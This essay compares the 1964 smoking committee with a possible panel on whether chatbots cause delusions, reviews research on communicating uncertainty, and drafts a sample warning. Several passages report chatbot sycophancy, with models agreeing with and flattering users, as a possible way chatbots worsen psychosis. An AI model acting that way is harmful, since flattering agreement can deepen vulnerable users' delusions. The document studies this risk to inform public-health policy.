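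On May 23, 1962, L. Edgar Prina, a reporter for the *Evening Star* in Washington, asked Kennedy at a press conference whether he agreed with the findings on smoking and what the government should do. Kennedy said that the matter was sensitive, that the stock market was in enough difficulty already, and that he would respond the following week. The White House then needed an answer, and within 15 days it approved a proposal for a committee that had been waiting since February. Terry announced the committee on June 7.

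### Choosing ten people

In July 1962 Terry invited the interested organisations to help draw up a list of candidates. They included the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying body), the industry's research committee, the health charities, the AMA, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. They agreed to exclude anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking, for or against, and listed 155 scientists and doctors. Each organisation could then strike out any name without giving a reason, and together they removed five. According to Peter Hamill, the government epidemiologist who ran the selection, the tobacco representatives did not ask to remove anyone.

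Hamill chose ten people from the remaining 150. He looked for working scientists who could argue outside their own subject, and he noted with approval that the group included "several great dissenters". He also wanted at least one person nominated by the industry's research body, and he picked two. The ten included a chemist, a statistician, a surgeon, a pharmacologist, several pathologists and physicians, and one epidemiologist. Shopland recalled in an interview with the Cancer History Project that many of them smoked.

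The committee lost its executive director before its first meeting because of the rule against public positions. Herman Kraybill, a government cancer scientist, told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests" that tobacco was a health hazard. The industry's public relations firm circulated the interview, and Kraybill had to step down. Terry never replaced him, and Hamill did both jobs until illness forced him to leave in July 1963.

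Terry also divided the work into two phases. In the first, the committee would decide only whether smoking was harmful and, if so, how harmful. In the second, a group with different expertise would recommend what to do about it. This made the first job easier, because a member could accept that cigarettes killed people without endorsing a tax or a ban.

### Six months that became fourteen

Terry hoped the committee would finish in about six months. It first met in November 1962 and spent its first two meetings planning its work. The industry had helped pay for a book summarising more than 6,000 older articles on tobacco, but most of the consultants who checked it judged its conclusions biased. The committee therefore used the book only as a guide to the literature and assessed the older studies itself.

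Terry had promised the members that they would have no deadline. On May 4, 1963, the assistant surgeon general, James Hundley, told them that they must either finish at once or let the Public Health Service complete the report. They were about halfway through and had not yet agreed on what would count as evidence of cause. They sent Hundley out of the room while they discussed it, then told him that they alone would write the report and that no official would review it before publication. Hundley accepted after they threatened to resign that day and call a press conference if he refused.

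This story comes from two committee members and Hamill, and it contradicts Hundley's official minutes, which LeMaistre and colleagues call deceptive. Hundley's reasons are therefore unknown. Terry's part in the episode is also unknown, because none of the members ever asked him about it.

The committee's members were independent, but they still made mistakes. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, drafted the chapter on cancer and gave heredity too much weight compared with the studies of smokers. In August 1963 Leonard Schuman, the only epidemiologist, used his 30 days of holiday to rewrite much of it. The report's most important chapter therefore depended heavily on one member having the training and time to correct it. Schuman told colleagues he would resign if Burdette's arguments prevailed. The committee sided with Schuman, and Burdette then considered resigning too.

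Terry released the report 14 months after the first meeting. He chose a Saturday so that the stock market would be closed and the Sunday papers would have room. About 200 reporters had an hour to read the report before they could ask questions and had to stay until the session ended.

### Deciding that an association is a cause

In response to the argument that statistics prove nothing, the committee conceded that statistical methods cannot prove cause, and stated that deciding whether an association is causal is "a matter of judgment". It then set out five criteria for that judgement and warned that no single one was enough. The next year Hill included all five among his nine points. Much of the evidence needed to apply these criteria to chatbots is missing.

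| Criterion | Question | Smoking and lung cancer in men | Chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different studies find the same association? | Yes, in case-control and cohort studies | Similar cases in several places, but few comparison groups |
| Strength | How much higher is the risk? | Nine to ten times for average smokers, at least 20 times for heavy smokers | Unknown |
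| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease in particular? | Smokers' overall death rate was 70% higher, a much smaller increase than for lung cancer | Poor, since doctors also report mania and suicidal thoughts |
| Time order | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, cohort studies recorded smoking before the cancer appeared | Unclear, because heavy use can be an early symptom |
| Coherence | Does it fit with what else is known? | Lung cancer increased after cigarettes became popular, and people who quit lowered their risk | Sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, but national statistics could not reveal a modest rise |

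The committee also considered the words "factor" and "determinant" before choosing "cause", and explained that no member used "cause" in an absolute sense. A disease can need several conditions at once, and each of them is a cause if the disease would not have occurred without it. That meaning suits chatbots. If someone with bipolar disorder would have stayed well this year without months of flattering replies from a chatbot, then the chatbot and the disorder were both causes of the episode. Doctors who describe a chatbot as one of several interacting factors have not ruled it out as a cause in this sense.

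The committee judged each disease separately. Besides its finding on lung cancer in men, it called smoking the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States. It wrote that the data on lung cancer in women were less extensive but "point in the same direction", which the CDC later paraphrased more definitely as "probable cause". The committee accepted that smoking was associated with emphysema, coronary heart disease and cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, but did not conclude that it caused them. It found the evidence on stomach cancer contradictory.

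Later Surgeon General's reports classed smoking as a cause of all those diseases. The committee's errors were therefore all missed harms, as one would expect from a group that demanded very strong evidence before using the word "cause". Grading limited the damage, because readers could see that the committee suspected a link with heart disease even though it would not call it causal.

The committee's worst error was calling smoking a "habituation" rather than an addiction. Shopland told the Cancer History Project that Maurice Seevers, the pharmacologist, had relied on the World Health Organization's definitions, which separated the two. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* adds that scientists did not yet fully understand nicotine's addictive properties, and that the committee had no member from psychology or the social sciences. The official position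 on addiction therefore depended partly on a choice of definition for 24 years, until Surgeon General C. Everett Koop reversed it in 1988. A panel on chatbots could make the same kind of mistake, since researchers disagree on what counts as a case of chatbot-linked delusion.

### What the report changed

According to the National Library of Medicine, 44% of Americans told Gallup in 1958 that smoking caused cancer, and 78% did in 1968. Kenneth Warner of the University of Michigan writes in the foreword to *Clearing the Air* that cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the three months after the report, but by only 5% over the whole year. Adults smoked an average of 4,345 cigarettes each in 1963, and the average has never been that high since.

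We cannot attribute the whole change in beliefs to the report. The first poll came six years before it, and in between, the press covered new studies and the British report. The answers also depended on the question. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40% of people called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27% called it a minor one, and the remaining third thought science had not yet settled the matter. The first two groups add up to 67%, but most of the fully convinced would be in the first. In a government survey the same year, more than 60% of smokers agreed with the industry's argument that the link was unproved because it was "only based on statistics", even though the committee had answered that argument.

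The early fall in smoking is better evidence of an effect because it followed the announcement so closely, but it did not last. By 1966 consumption was 4,197 cigarettes per adult, only 3.4% below the peak. It then fell for four years while broadcasters had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertising. When cigarette advertisements left the air in 1971, broadcasters no longer had to carry the free messages, and consumption rose again. The steady decline began in 1973, and CDC attributes the long-term fall to many influences, including taxes, advertising rules and medicines that help people quit. Smoking had also declined in some groups before the report appeared. The share of doctors who smoked, for example, fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964.

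Some of those later measures might never have happened without the report, however. Congress, for instance, ordered the first warning label the year after it appeared. The industry was also spending heavily to encourage smoking, and consumption might have kept rising otherwise. The report's effect was probably larger than the 5% fall in 1964 and certainly smaller than the whole decline since 1963.

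### Three objections to the committee

Critics can fairly object that the government already had strong evidence in 1957. In 1959 leading researchers, including the statistician Jerome Cornfield, argued that if cigarettes had been a new product, without addicted users or a rich industry behind them, people would have regarded the evidence as "beyond dispute". American lung cancer deaths rose from under 27,000 in 1955 to 41,000 in 1962. An earlier warning could not have prevented most of those deaths, because the disease usually takes decades to develop, but it could have protected people who started or continued smoking in those years.

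The weak response to Burney's 1957 statement does not show that the committee was necessary. Its defenders can argue that hardly anyone listened until a more credible body repeated his conclusion. But Burney had barely tried to reach the public, whereas Terry held a nationally televised press conference, and nobody knows what a televised warning in 1957 would have achieved. The Public Health Service could also have told the public in 1957 what its scientists believed and how sure they were, and then appointed a committee to settle the details.

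David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School also objected to the exclusion of experts, writing to the White House in August 1962 that the selection rules amounted to "a popularity contest". He argued that they shut out the best scientists, because almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand. This matters more as the evidence gets stronger, because more of the people who know it well will have said what they think. The rules were also lopsided, since a heavy smoker with a personal reason to doubt the studies could serve, but a scientist who had read and publicly accepted them could not.

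In the committee's defense, its members were specialists in the relevant methods and consulted 155 outside experts. Since none of the members had taken a public side, opponents could not dismiss their verdict as an opinion they already held. The CDC attributes much of the report's authority to this procedure. This defense is convincing about the report's credibility but less so about its accuracy, given the two lost meetings and the trouble with the cancer chapter. Barring people with a financial interest, while inviting the leading researchers to give evidence, would have kept most of the benefit.

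Members of the public also protested the industry's role. Nancy Jones of Minnesota asked Terry how a committee "selected in part from names submitted by the tobacco industry" could be unbiased. The industry vetoed nobody, and the two members it had nominated agreed to a report that condemned its product. This was more persuasive than a verdict from ten known opponents of smoking would have been. But the industry hardly needed its veto, because the rule against taking public positions on smoking had already excluded its best-known critics. Kraybill lost his job under the same rule. The companies attacked the report for decades, even though they had helped choose the committee.

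### Warnings issued without a committee

The surgeon general's office still draws on the authority it gained in 1964, but it now often speaks after much less work. In May 2023 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory concluding that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for young people. In June 2024 he called for warning labels on the platforms in a newspaper essay. He wrote that the labels would remind families that social media "has not been proved safe", and he cited the success of cigarette labels.

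Psychologists disagreed about Murthy's proposed warning label for social media, as Sternlicht reported in *Some child psychologists say U.S. surgeon general's call for social media warning* (2024). Chris Ferguson of Stetson University saw no good evidence for Murthy's claims, while Jean Twenge of San Diego State University called a label a "great first step". Jacqueline Nesi of Brown University agreed that the government could not wait for perfect information but thought that a badly designed label could do more harm than good. Murthy's wording makes a very weak claim, since nobody can prove that anything is completely safe, but the comparison with cigarettes suggests a much stronger one. The 1964 committee had compared the risks of smokers and non-smokers across thousands of articles before cigarettes carried a warning label, and Murthy had no equivalent review to cite.

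The screen-use advisory of May 2026 went further in its advice, although HHS had done no systematic review for it. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance how they will search for studies and which ones they will include, so that they cannot pick only those that suit them. The advisory's writers searched electronically for research and added material that experts suggested. According to The Star, they were staff of the surgeon general's office and the health department, including Stefanie Spear, a close adviser to Kennedy, the health secretary. The 1964 rule would have kept Kennedy off the committee because he often criticises screen time, but his own department reviewed the evidence for the advisory.

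Outside researchers thought the result was stated too confidently. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, said it "comes across as a little too certain". Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that children who are already struggling are more likely to spend time online. The 1964 committee would have treated this as a question of time order, and the advisory admitted that the order was unclear for autism.

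The claims later became stronger. By July 2026 Stephanie Haridopolos, who had helped write the advisory, was interim surgeon general. *Too much screen time may trigger lasting brain delays* (Quill, 2026) reports her warning that screen time can trigger delays in children's attention, memory and language. The advisory had mostly described associations between screens and these problems, which is a weaker claim. The difference may come from the reporter's summary, but a committee that controlled its own text would have given journalists a fixed wording to check.

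Not every recommendation in an advisory needs a 14-month review. Much of the advice in this one, such as taking phones out of bedrooms overnight, places little burden on families and would be reasonable on modest evidence. But HHS also asked schools to keep phones away from pupils all day and technology companies to display a warning before each use. Those measures affect millions of people who have not chosen them, so the evidence for them needed a more careful check. Dividing the work into two phases, as in 1964, would have helped because readers could have judged the evidence before they saw the proposals.

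### A review with regular updates

The International AI Safety Report also has to deal with fast-moving evidence, but does so differently. Governments created it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. National governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) nominated members of the advisory panel for the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

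The organisers of the International AI Safety Report did not exclude people with known opinions. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years, and the 1964 rule would have barred him. The writers include specialists from universities and from organisations that work on AI risk. Choosing specialists avoids the trouble the smoking committee had with unfamiliar material, but makes it easier for sceptics to argue that the writers had made up their minds. Governments nominate an advisory panel, much as the interested organisations nominated committee members in 1962, but the panel gives only technical feedback. As in 1964, the writers assess the evidence without recommending policies.

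The main innovation is the interim update. In October 2025, between the first and second editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a short update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on what AI systems could do and the resulting risks. A month later, Bengio and colleagues published another on technical safeguards and risk management. Each covered one part of the subject, so the authors could correct an outdated section without redoing the whole report.

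This model has limits for judging whether chatbots cause delusions. The report covers the emerging risks of general-purpose AI as a whole, and mental health is a small part of that. The second edition came out in February 2026, eight months before the Vanderbilt hospital study made the news. A panel that dealt only with mental health could publish an update when such a study appeared, and would have room for separate verdicts on whether chatbots start psychosis, worsen it or only supply its content.

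### Reviewing a product that changes within months

The smoking committee could take 14 months because cigarettes changed little in that time. Chatbots change much faster. A 14-month review of GPT-4o that began in April 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made the model too sycophantic, would have ended in June 2026. By then the model already had several successors, so a verdict would have come too late to help most users.

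A panel can reduce this problem by judging a behaviour instead of a product. Whether months of agreement from a chatbot can worsen psychosis is a question about people, so the answer should stay roughly the same from one model to the next. Researchers can separately test how often each model agrees with delusions, and repeat the test within weeks of each release. Regulators already divide the work on toxic chemicals this way. Experts decide whether a substance causes cancer, and laboratories measure how much of it each product contains. For chatbots, a panel of clinicians, epidemiologists and statisticians could judge whether the behaviour is harmful, and an AI safety institute could test models as they change and publish the results.

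Reviewing the existing studies would take much less time than in 1964, since far fewer bear directly on chatbots and delusions. But the smoking committee did no new research because it could draw on studies that had followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years. Nobody has done the equivalent for chatbot users and non-users, and a review panel cannot make up for that missing comparison. For now, such a panel would be most useful if it published its definition of a case, its criteria for judging cause, a provisional verdict on each claim, and the data it would need to reach a firmer one.

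In 1964 the main evidence against smoking came from independent researchers, and the committee only invited the tobacco companies to submit information. A panel on chatbots would depend on developers for records of use, since much of that data belongs to them. It would have to work with companies more closely than the 1964 committee did, while giving them less influence over its membership. Companies could object to a proposed member if they gave reasons and the panel published them. They could check the text for factual errors, but the panel should decide what to change. If a company refused to share data, the panel could report the refusal alongside its verdict, so that readers would know why the evidence was limited.

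Excluding anyone who has taken a public position would do more damage now than it did in 1962. Psychiatrists such as Østergaard, who noticed the problem early, have all taken one, and a panel without them would have to learn the subject from the beginning. These psychiatrists could serve as expert witnesses, as the smoking committee's consultants did, while people without a stake in the debate cast the votes. The members should also have a written guarantee that they control the text and the date of publication. Terry gave the smoking committee only a spoken promise, and the members had to threaten to resign to enforce it.

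They would also need to know what happens after the verdict. In the foreword to the 1964 report, Terry pledged that the Public Health Service would carry out a "prompt and thorough review" of what action to take. The CDC notes that this second phase never fully took place. An agency that assigns the evidence and the remedies to separate groups should therefore appoint the remedies group before the evidence group reports, and give it a deadline.

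## Putting the uncertainty into words

When officials write up a panel's provisional verdict for the public, they often leave out their doubts because they fear that people will trust them less, as British officials did about the safety of beef before 1996. Researchers have since tested that fear in dozens of experiments. Admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust in an authority very little, but some ways of admitting it reduce trust more than others.

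### What admitting uncertainty costs

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups and show them the same text, except that one version admits some uncertainty. They then ask everyone how credible the text is and what they think of its subject. A 2025 meta-analysis pooled the results of 71 such experiments from 43 articles, with 62,895 people in total.

The researchers sorted uncertainty into three kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge, as when an agency writes that it remains to be seen whether a drug works. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or between studies. Technical uncertainty is imprecision in a measurement, which writers often give as a range, such as 16 to 24 people in every 100.

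They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and a minus sign means that admitting uncertainty made people less favourable.

| Kind of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes to the subject |
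|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge (epistemic) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.10) |
| Disagreement among experts (consensus) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) |
| Imprecise measurement (technical) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |

All of these effects are tiny. If we picked one reader at random from each group, a d of 0.09 means that the reader who learned about the gap in knowledge would find the text more credible about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A d of −0.15 means that the reader who saw the range would have the more favourable attitude about 46% of the time. The −0.15 estimate comes from only three experiments, and the interval for 0.09 reaches zero. None of the three kinds had a clear effect on what people intended to do.

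When the researchers combined all three kinds of uncertainty, admitting uncertainty slightly lowered credibility on health topics (d = −0.08) but not on technology or the environment. A statement about chatbots and delusions concerns both health and technology, so it is unclear which result applies. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies on the narrower question of whether people trust a source less when it communicates uncertainty. It found no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 studies found none individually.

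### Ranges and vague hedges

How authorities admit uncertainty matters more. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges in four online experiments on 4,249 people in Britain. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a note that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

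Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. Chance could explain the small drop with the range, but not the one-point drop with the hedge. Trust in the people who had written the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. Across all four experiments, the hedge lowered trust in the number more than the range did (d = 0.55 compared with 0.15), and the range had practically no effect on trust in the source.

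On October 15, 2019, the researchers tested the range on the BBC News website, which randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Of these visitors, 1,531 answered questions about it. Readers who saw that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people.

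Two smaller results matter for drafting a statement. Adding the word "estimated" alone did not make readers think a number was less certain. Halving or doubling the width of the range didn't change how uncertain the number seemed either, probably because people who know little about unemployment statistics can't tell a wide range from a narrow one. A writer who gives a range therefore needs to say whether it is wide.

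The comparison was a little unfair because the hedge gave readers less information. Someone who learns only that a number could be higher or lower has good reason to trust it less. Most of the experiments also concerned official statistics, and van der Bles and colleagues note that they did not test emotionally charged subjects such as a reader's own health.

Nobody has measured the risk from chatbots, so an agency writing about them has no range to give. It should not instead give a precise figure that measures something else. A reader could easily mistake the 0.013% from Vanderbilt, for example, for the chance of becoming ill. The agency can still say exactly how many cases doctors have described, which comparison nobody has made, and when it will review the evidence again. Like "somewhat higher or lower", "more research is needed" expresses doubt without giving readers any idea how much.

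### Trust now and trust later

These experiments measured people's reactions to a single message. An authority that speaks early will probably have to speak again, so it also needs to know how people react when the news is bad or the first statement turns out to be wrong.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features, and others read vague, reassuring messages. Open descriptions of the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

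Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the work, defends the loss of acceptance in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. He calls the hesitancy "reason-based" and thinks authorities can still answer it by explaining why vaccination may be advisable. That defence is weaker in an emergency, when authorities may have little time to change people's minds. For chatbots, the equivalent drawback is that fewer heavy users will follow a warning that admits how weak its evidence is. In the threshold rule, this lowers B, the benefit of warning people when the harm is real.

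Candour may also lower C, the cost of a false alarm. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when later evidence contradicts an announcement. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. For half of them, the representative said, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective". For the other half, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and admitted there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

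At first the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered either. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). The groups then clearly differed in trust, but the difference in willingness was smaller (d = 0.20) and could have been due to chance.

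The cautious announcement protected trust even though it was also wrong, since 40% is outside the range it gave. But the confident announcement promised that the government would lift restrictions, while the cautious one said only that it might. We can't tell whether the range, the explanation or the weaker promise made the difference. The scenario was also imaginary, and people were judging someone they had first read about one paragraph earlier.

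Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in December 2020 and found that giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine did not reduce their intention to take it. When the results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a statement from an invented health authority that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When later evidence overturned the statement, admitting uncertainty at the outset protected the authority against a loss of trust. An agency that tells the public chatbots are safe risks a similar loss of trust if later evidence shows otherwise.

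### Doubt that outruns the evidence

Authorities can also exaggerate uncertainty. The CDC's web page on vaccines and autism used to explain that there was no link, but in 2025 the agency changed it to tell readers that studies "have not ruled out the possibility". *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) describes an experiment in which Robert Böhm and colleagues showed the old version to one group of American adults, the new version to another and neither to a third. The experiment had 2,989 participants, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less, regardless of their politics.

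Besides expressing doubt, the new page accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. That accusation would lower trust by itself, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the uncertainty. The phrase "have not ruled out" is still misleading because, like Vivek Murthy's "has not been proved safe", it would be true of almost anything. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of Böhm's co-authors, argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt out of proportion to the evidence. For chatbots the uncertainty is large and real, so an agency should admit it and also describe the evidence that raised its suspicions.

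People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to an admission of doubt. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that people would trust a message less when it expressed uncertainty about evidence they already agreed with, and their results supported this. Someone sure that a chatbot made a relative ill might therefore distrust a hedged warning, while an enthusiastic user might think it fair. An average effect near zero could conceal such opposite reactions. But van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in reactions to immigration statistics, a divisive subject in Britain, and did not find it.

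How an agency describes scientific disagreement can also affect its credibility. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on the suspected link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People tended to find sources less credible when half of the experts asserted a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Nearly all the researchers who disagree about whether chatbots start psychosis accept that nobody has run the necessary comparison. An agency can truthfully report that shared view instead of describing two camps.

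Even if candour did reduce trust, an authority would not be justified in hiding its doubts. A researcher interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust is valuable only when placed in those who deserve it. An agency that keeps the public's trust by hiding what it doesn't know leads people to rely on it more than they should.

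### How readers take "linked to"

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* ranks common phrases by how strongly they claim that one thing causes another. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" makes no causal claim, and "linked to" is ambiguous. "Might increase" is a tentative causal claim, "can increase" means the cause operates at least sometimes, and "increases" is a flat causal claim.

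Readers don't notice all of these steps. Adams and colleagues asked people to rate or rank headlines by how strongly they implied a cause. The replication study *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* reports that participants did not consistently distinguish "associated with" from "linked to" or "might". An agency that replaces "may cause" with "is associated with" because its lawyers want weaker wording probably changes nothing for most of its audience.

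Many readers also infer a cause where the writer meant only an association. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, used invented words such as "Themaglin" and "Pneuben" so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They told people that one thing was associated with a higher risk of the other and asked which was more likely to cause which. In 87% of answers, people chose the first thing as the cause of the second. If people had read the statement as only an association, their answers should have split about evenly.

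That question forced people to choose a cause, so Gershman and Ullman added a third option in another study of 100 people: that some other factor explained the association. People still usually chose the causal reading when the statement mentioned a higher or lower risk. When the statement was simply "X is associated with Y", 47% did. The words "increased risk" therefore seem to be much of the reason people infer a cause. But the samples were small, and people may reason differently about chatbots than about Themaglin.

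In an experiment in an introductory statistics course at an American university, the phrasing of a result changed how confident students were that one thing caused the other. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) found that readers understood caveats and did not find stories that included them duller. A separate sentence explaining why the association might not be causal is therefore likely to work better than a cautious verb.

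The agency does not write the headlines, either. *Claims of causality in health news* tested suggesting changes to press releases so that the strength of their causal claims matched the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time with the suggestions and 52% without them, and the main claims in the stories barely differed. The agency can do a little better by supplying a short, accurate sentence that would work as a headline, but it should expect some newspapers to write "linked to psychosis" anyway.

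### Scales that pair words with probabilities

People read very different probabilities into phrases such as "likely" and "we are fairly confident". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, therefore gives each term a fixed meaning. In its reports, "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The IPCC also uses a separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent that evidence is.

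A fixed scale of likelihood terms makes writers consistent, since two chapter teams that write "likely" have to mean the same thing, but it doesn't guarantee that readers understand them. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. Readers tended to take the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Their interpretations came closer to the official meanings when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words. An agency that uses such a scale should therefore write "very likely (at least 90%)" every time, and not rely on a key at the front of the document.

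Medicine has a comparable scale called GRADE, which reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues tested it in 2023 in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*. They wrote several summaries of a trial of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. One version described the uncertainty in GRADE's standard phrases, another described it in plain language, and a third did not mention it. They analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians.

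Plain language worked best. Among people who saw no margin of error, 37% of Americans who read the plain version correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those who read nothing about uncertainty. In Norway the figures were 53% and 42%. The GRADE phrases helped somewhat in the United States (33%) but not in Norway (42%). Plain language also doubled the odds of correctly answering whether enough was known to be sure, while the result for GRADE was inconclusive. Printing a margin of error raised correct answers about precision from almost none to between 21% and 36%, so most people still misunderstood it.

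Those results favour plain sentences over official scales, but about half of readers or more misunderstood even the best version. Saying nothing is worse, because people tend to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which a note about the quality of the evidence reduced that tendency. Telling people that the evidence was poor also lowered their trust and made them less likely to adopt the measure, which is reasonable when the evidence is poor.

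### Writing the statement

An agency can put these findings into practice by separating four things that press releases usually run together:

1. **What is known.** Describe the observations, with counts, and avoid "linked to" and "increased risk". If there is another explanation for the observations, give it in the next sentence.
2. **What is not known.** Name the missing comparison or measurement, and don't settle for "more research is needed".
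3. **How sure the authority is.** Give a probability for each claim, in words and figures together, and explain that it is a judgement if nobody has measured it.
4. **What would change its mind.** Describe the result that would strengthen the statement and the result that would lead the agency to withdraw it, with a date for the next review.

The fourth part is partly an extrapolation. In Batteux and colleagues' experiment, the representative explained why the estimate was imprecise but did not mention what might change it. Including this is still sensible, because people who know in advance that a statement may change have less reason to feel misled when it does. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites some evidence, though only correlational, that readers judge a tentative article more kindly if they then read that provisional results are an acceptable part of science.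 *Transparency in Public Health* (D'Agostino McGowan, 2022) describes a randomised trial in which openness about why officials were making a recommendation could increase the number of people who followed it.

Suppose an agency's press office drafts this sentence: "Experts warn that AI chatbots have been linked to psychosis and may put users at increased risk." Most readers would conclude that chatbots make people psychotic. The sentence leaves out which users are in danger and how strong the evidence is. It also doesn't distinguish between causing psychosis and worsening it, although the evidence for the two claims is very different. A revised version could read as follows.

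| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Known | Doctors at one American medical centre have described 28 patients whose psychosis got worse while they were using a chatbot. Some may have used it more because they were already becoming ill. |
| Not known | Nobody has compared heavy chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots little. We therefore don't know how many people are affected, or whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. |
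| How sure | We think it more likely than not (above 50%) that long conversations with a chatbot that agrees with everything can worsen a psychosis that has already begun. This is our judgement, and nobody has measured it. |
| What would change our mind | We will strengthen this statement if patients who get help to cut down relapse less often than those who don't. We will withdraw it if a trial large enough to show a difference finds none. We will report again in six months. |

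The 50% is an example, and a real panel would have to supply its own figure. The count of 28 comes from Bergson and colleagues, and an agency should check with them that "got worse while they were using" is a fair summary. The opening words "experts warn" were cut because telling the public that experts agree is a separate decision that depends on its own evidence.

The revised version is several times as long as the draft, and journalists will shorten it, so the agency should write the short version itself: "Long chatbot conversations probably make some people's psychosis worse, but nobody knows whether they can start one." This keeps the distinction that matters most to readers, between people who are already ill and everyone else. It is still a causal claim, but a hedged one that the agency has decided it can defend.

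Before publishing, the agency can show the short version to a few hundred people and ask them whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. The correct answer is that nobody knows. If many answer yes, the short version needs rewriting, even if the agency's scientists think it is accurate. Harpviken recommends testing new messages where possible. An online test like this would take days, a short delay even for an urgent warning.

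## Saying that experts agree

Authorities who open a warning with "experts warn" are asking readers who can't judge the evidence to trust people who can. Some go further and publish a consensus message, which states what share of experts agree on a claim. The best known is "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". Psychologists have tested such messages in dozens of experiments and have argued for years about the results. The messages raise people's estimates of how many scientists agree, but they change people's own beliefs much less and their support for action hardly at all. Nearly all the experiments used messages of overwhelming agreement, whereas researchers still disagree about chatbots and delusions.

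### The gateway belief model

Few people can check climate science for themselves, but most can reason that a conclusion is probably right if nearly all the specialists have reached it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes this as a mental shortcut that consensus implies correctness. But many people don't know that the specialists agree. In a 2014 survey, only 12% of Americans put agreement among climate scientists at 90% or higher.

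That survey helped motivate *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), which proposed the gateway belief model. According to this theory, raising a person's perceived consensus (their estimate of how many experts agree) changes their own beliefs, which in turn change their support for action.

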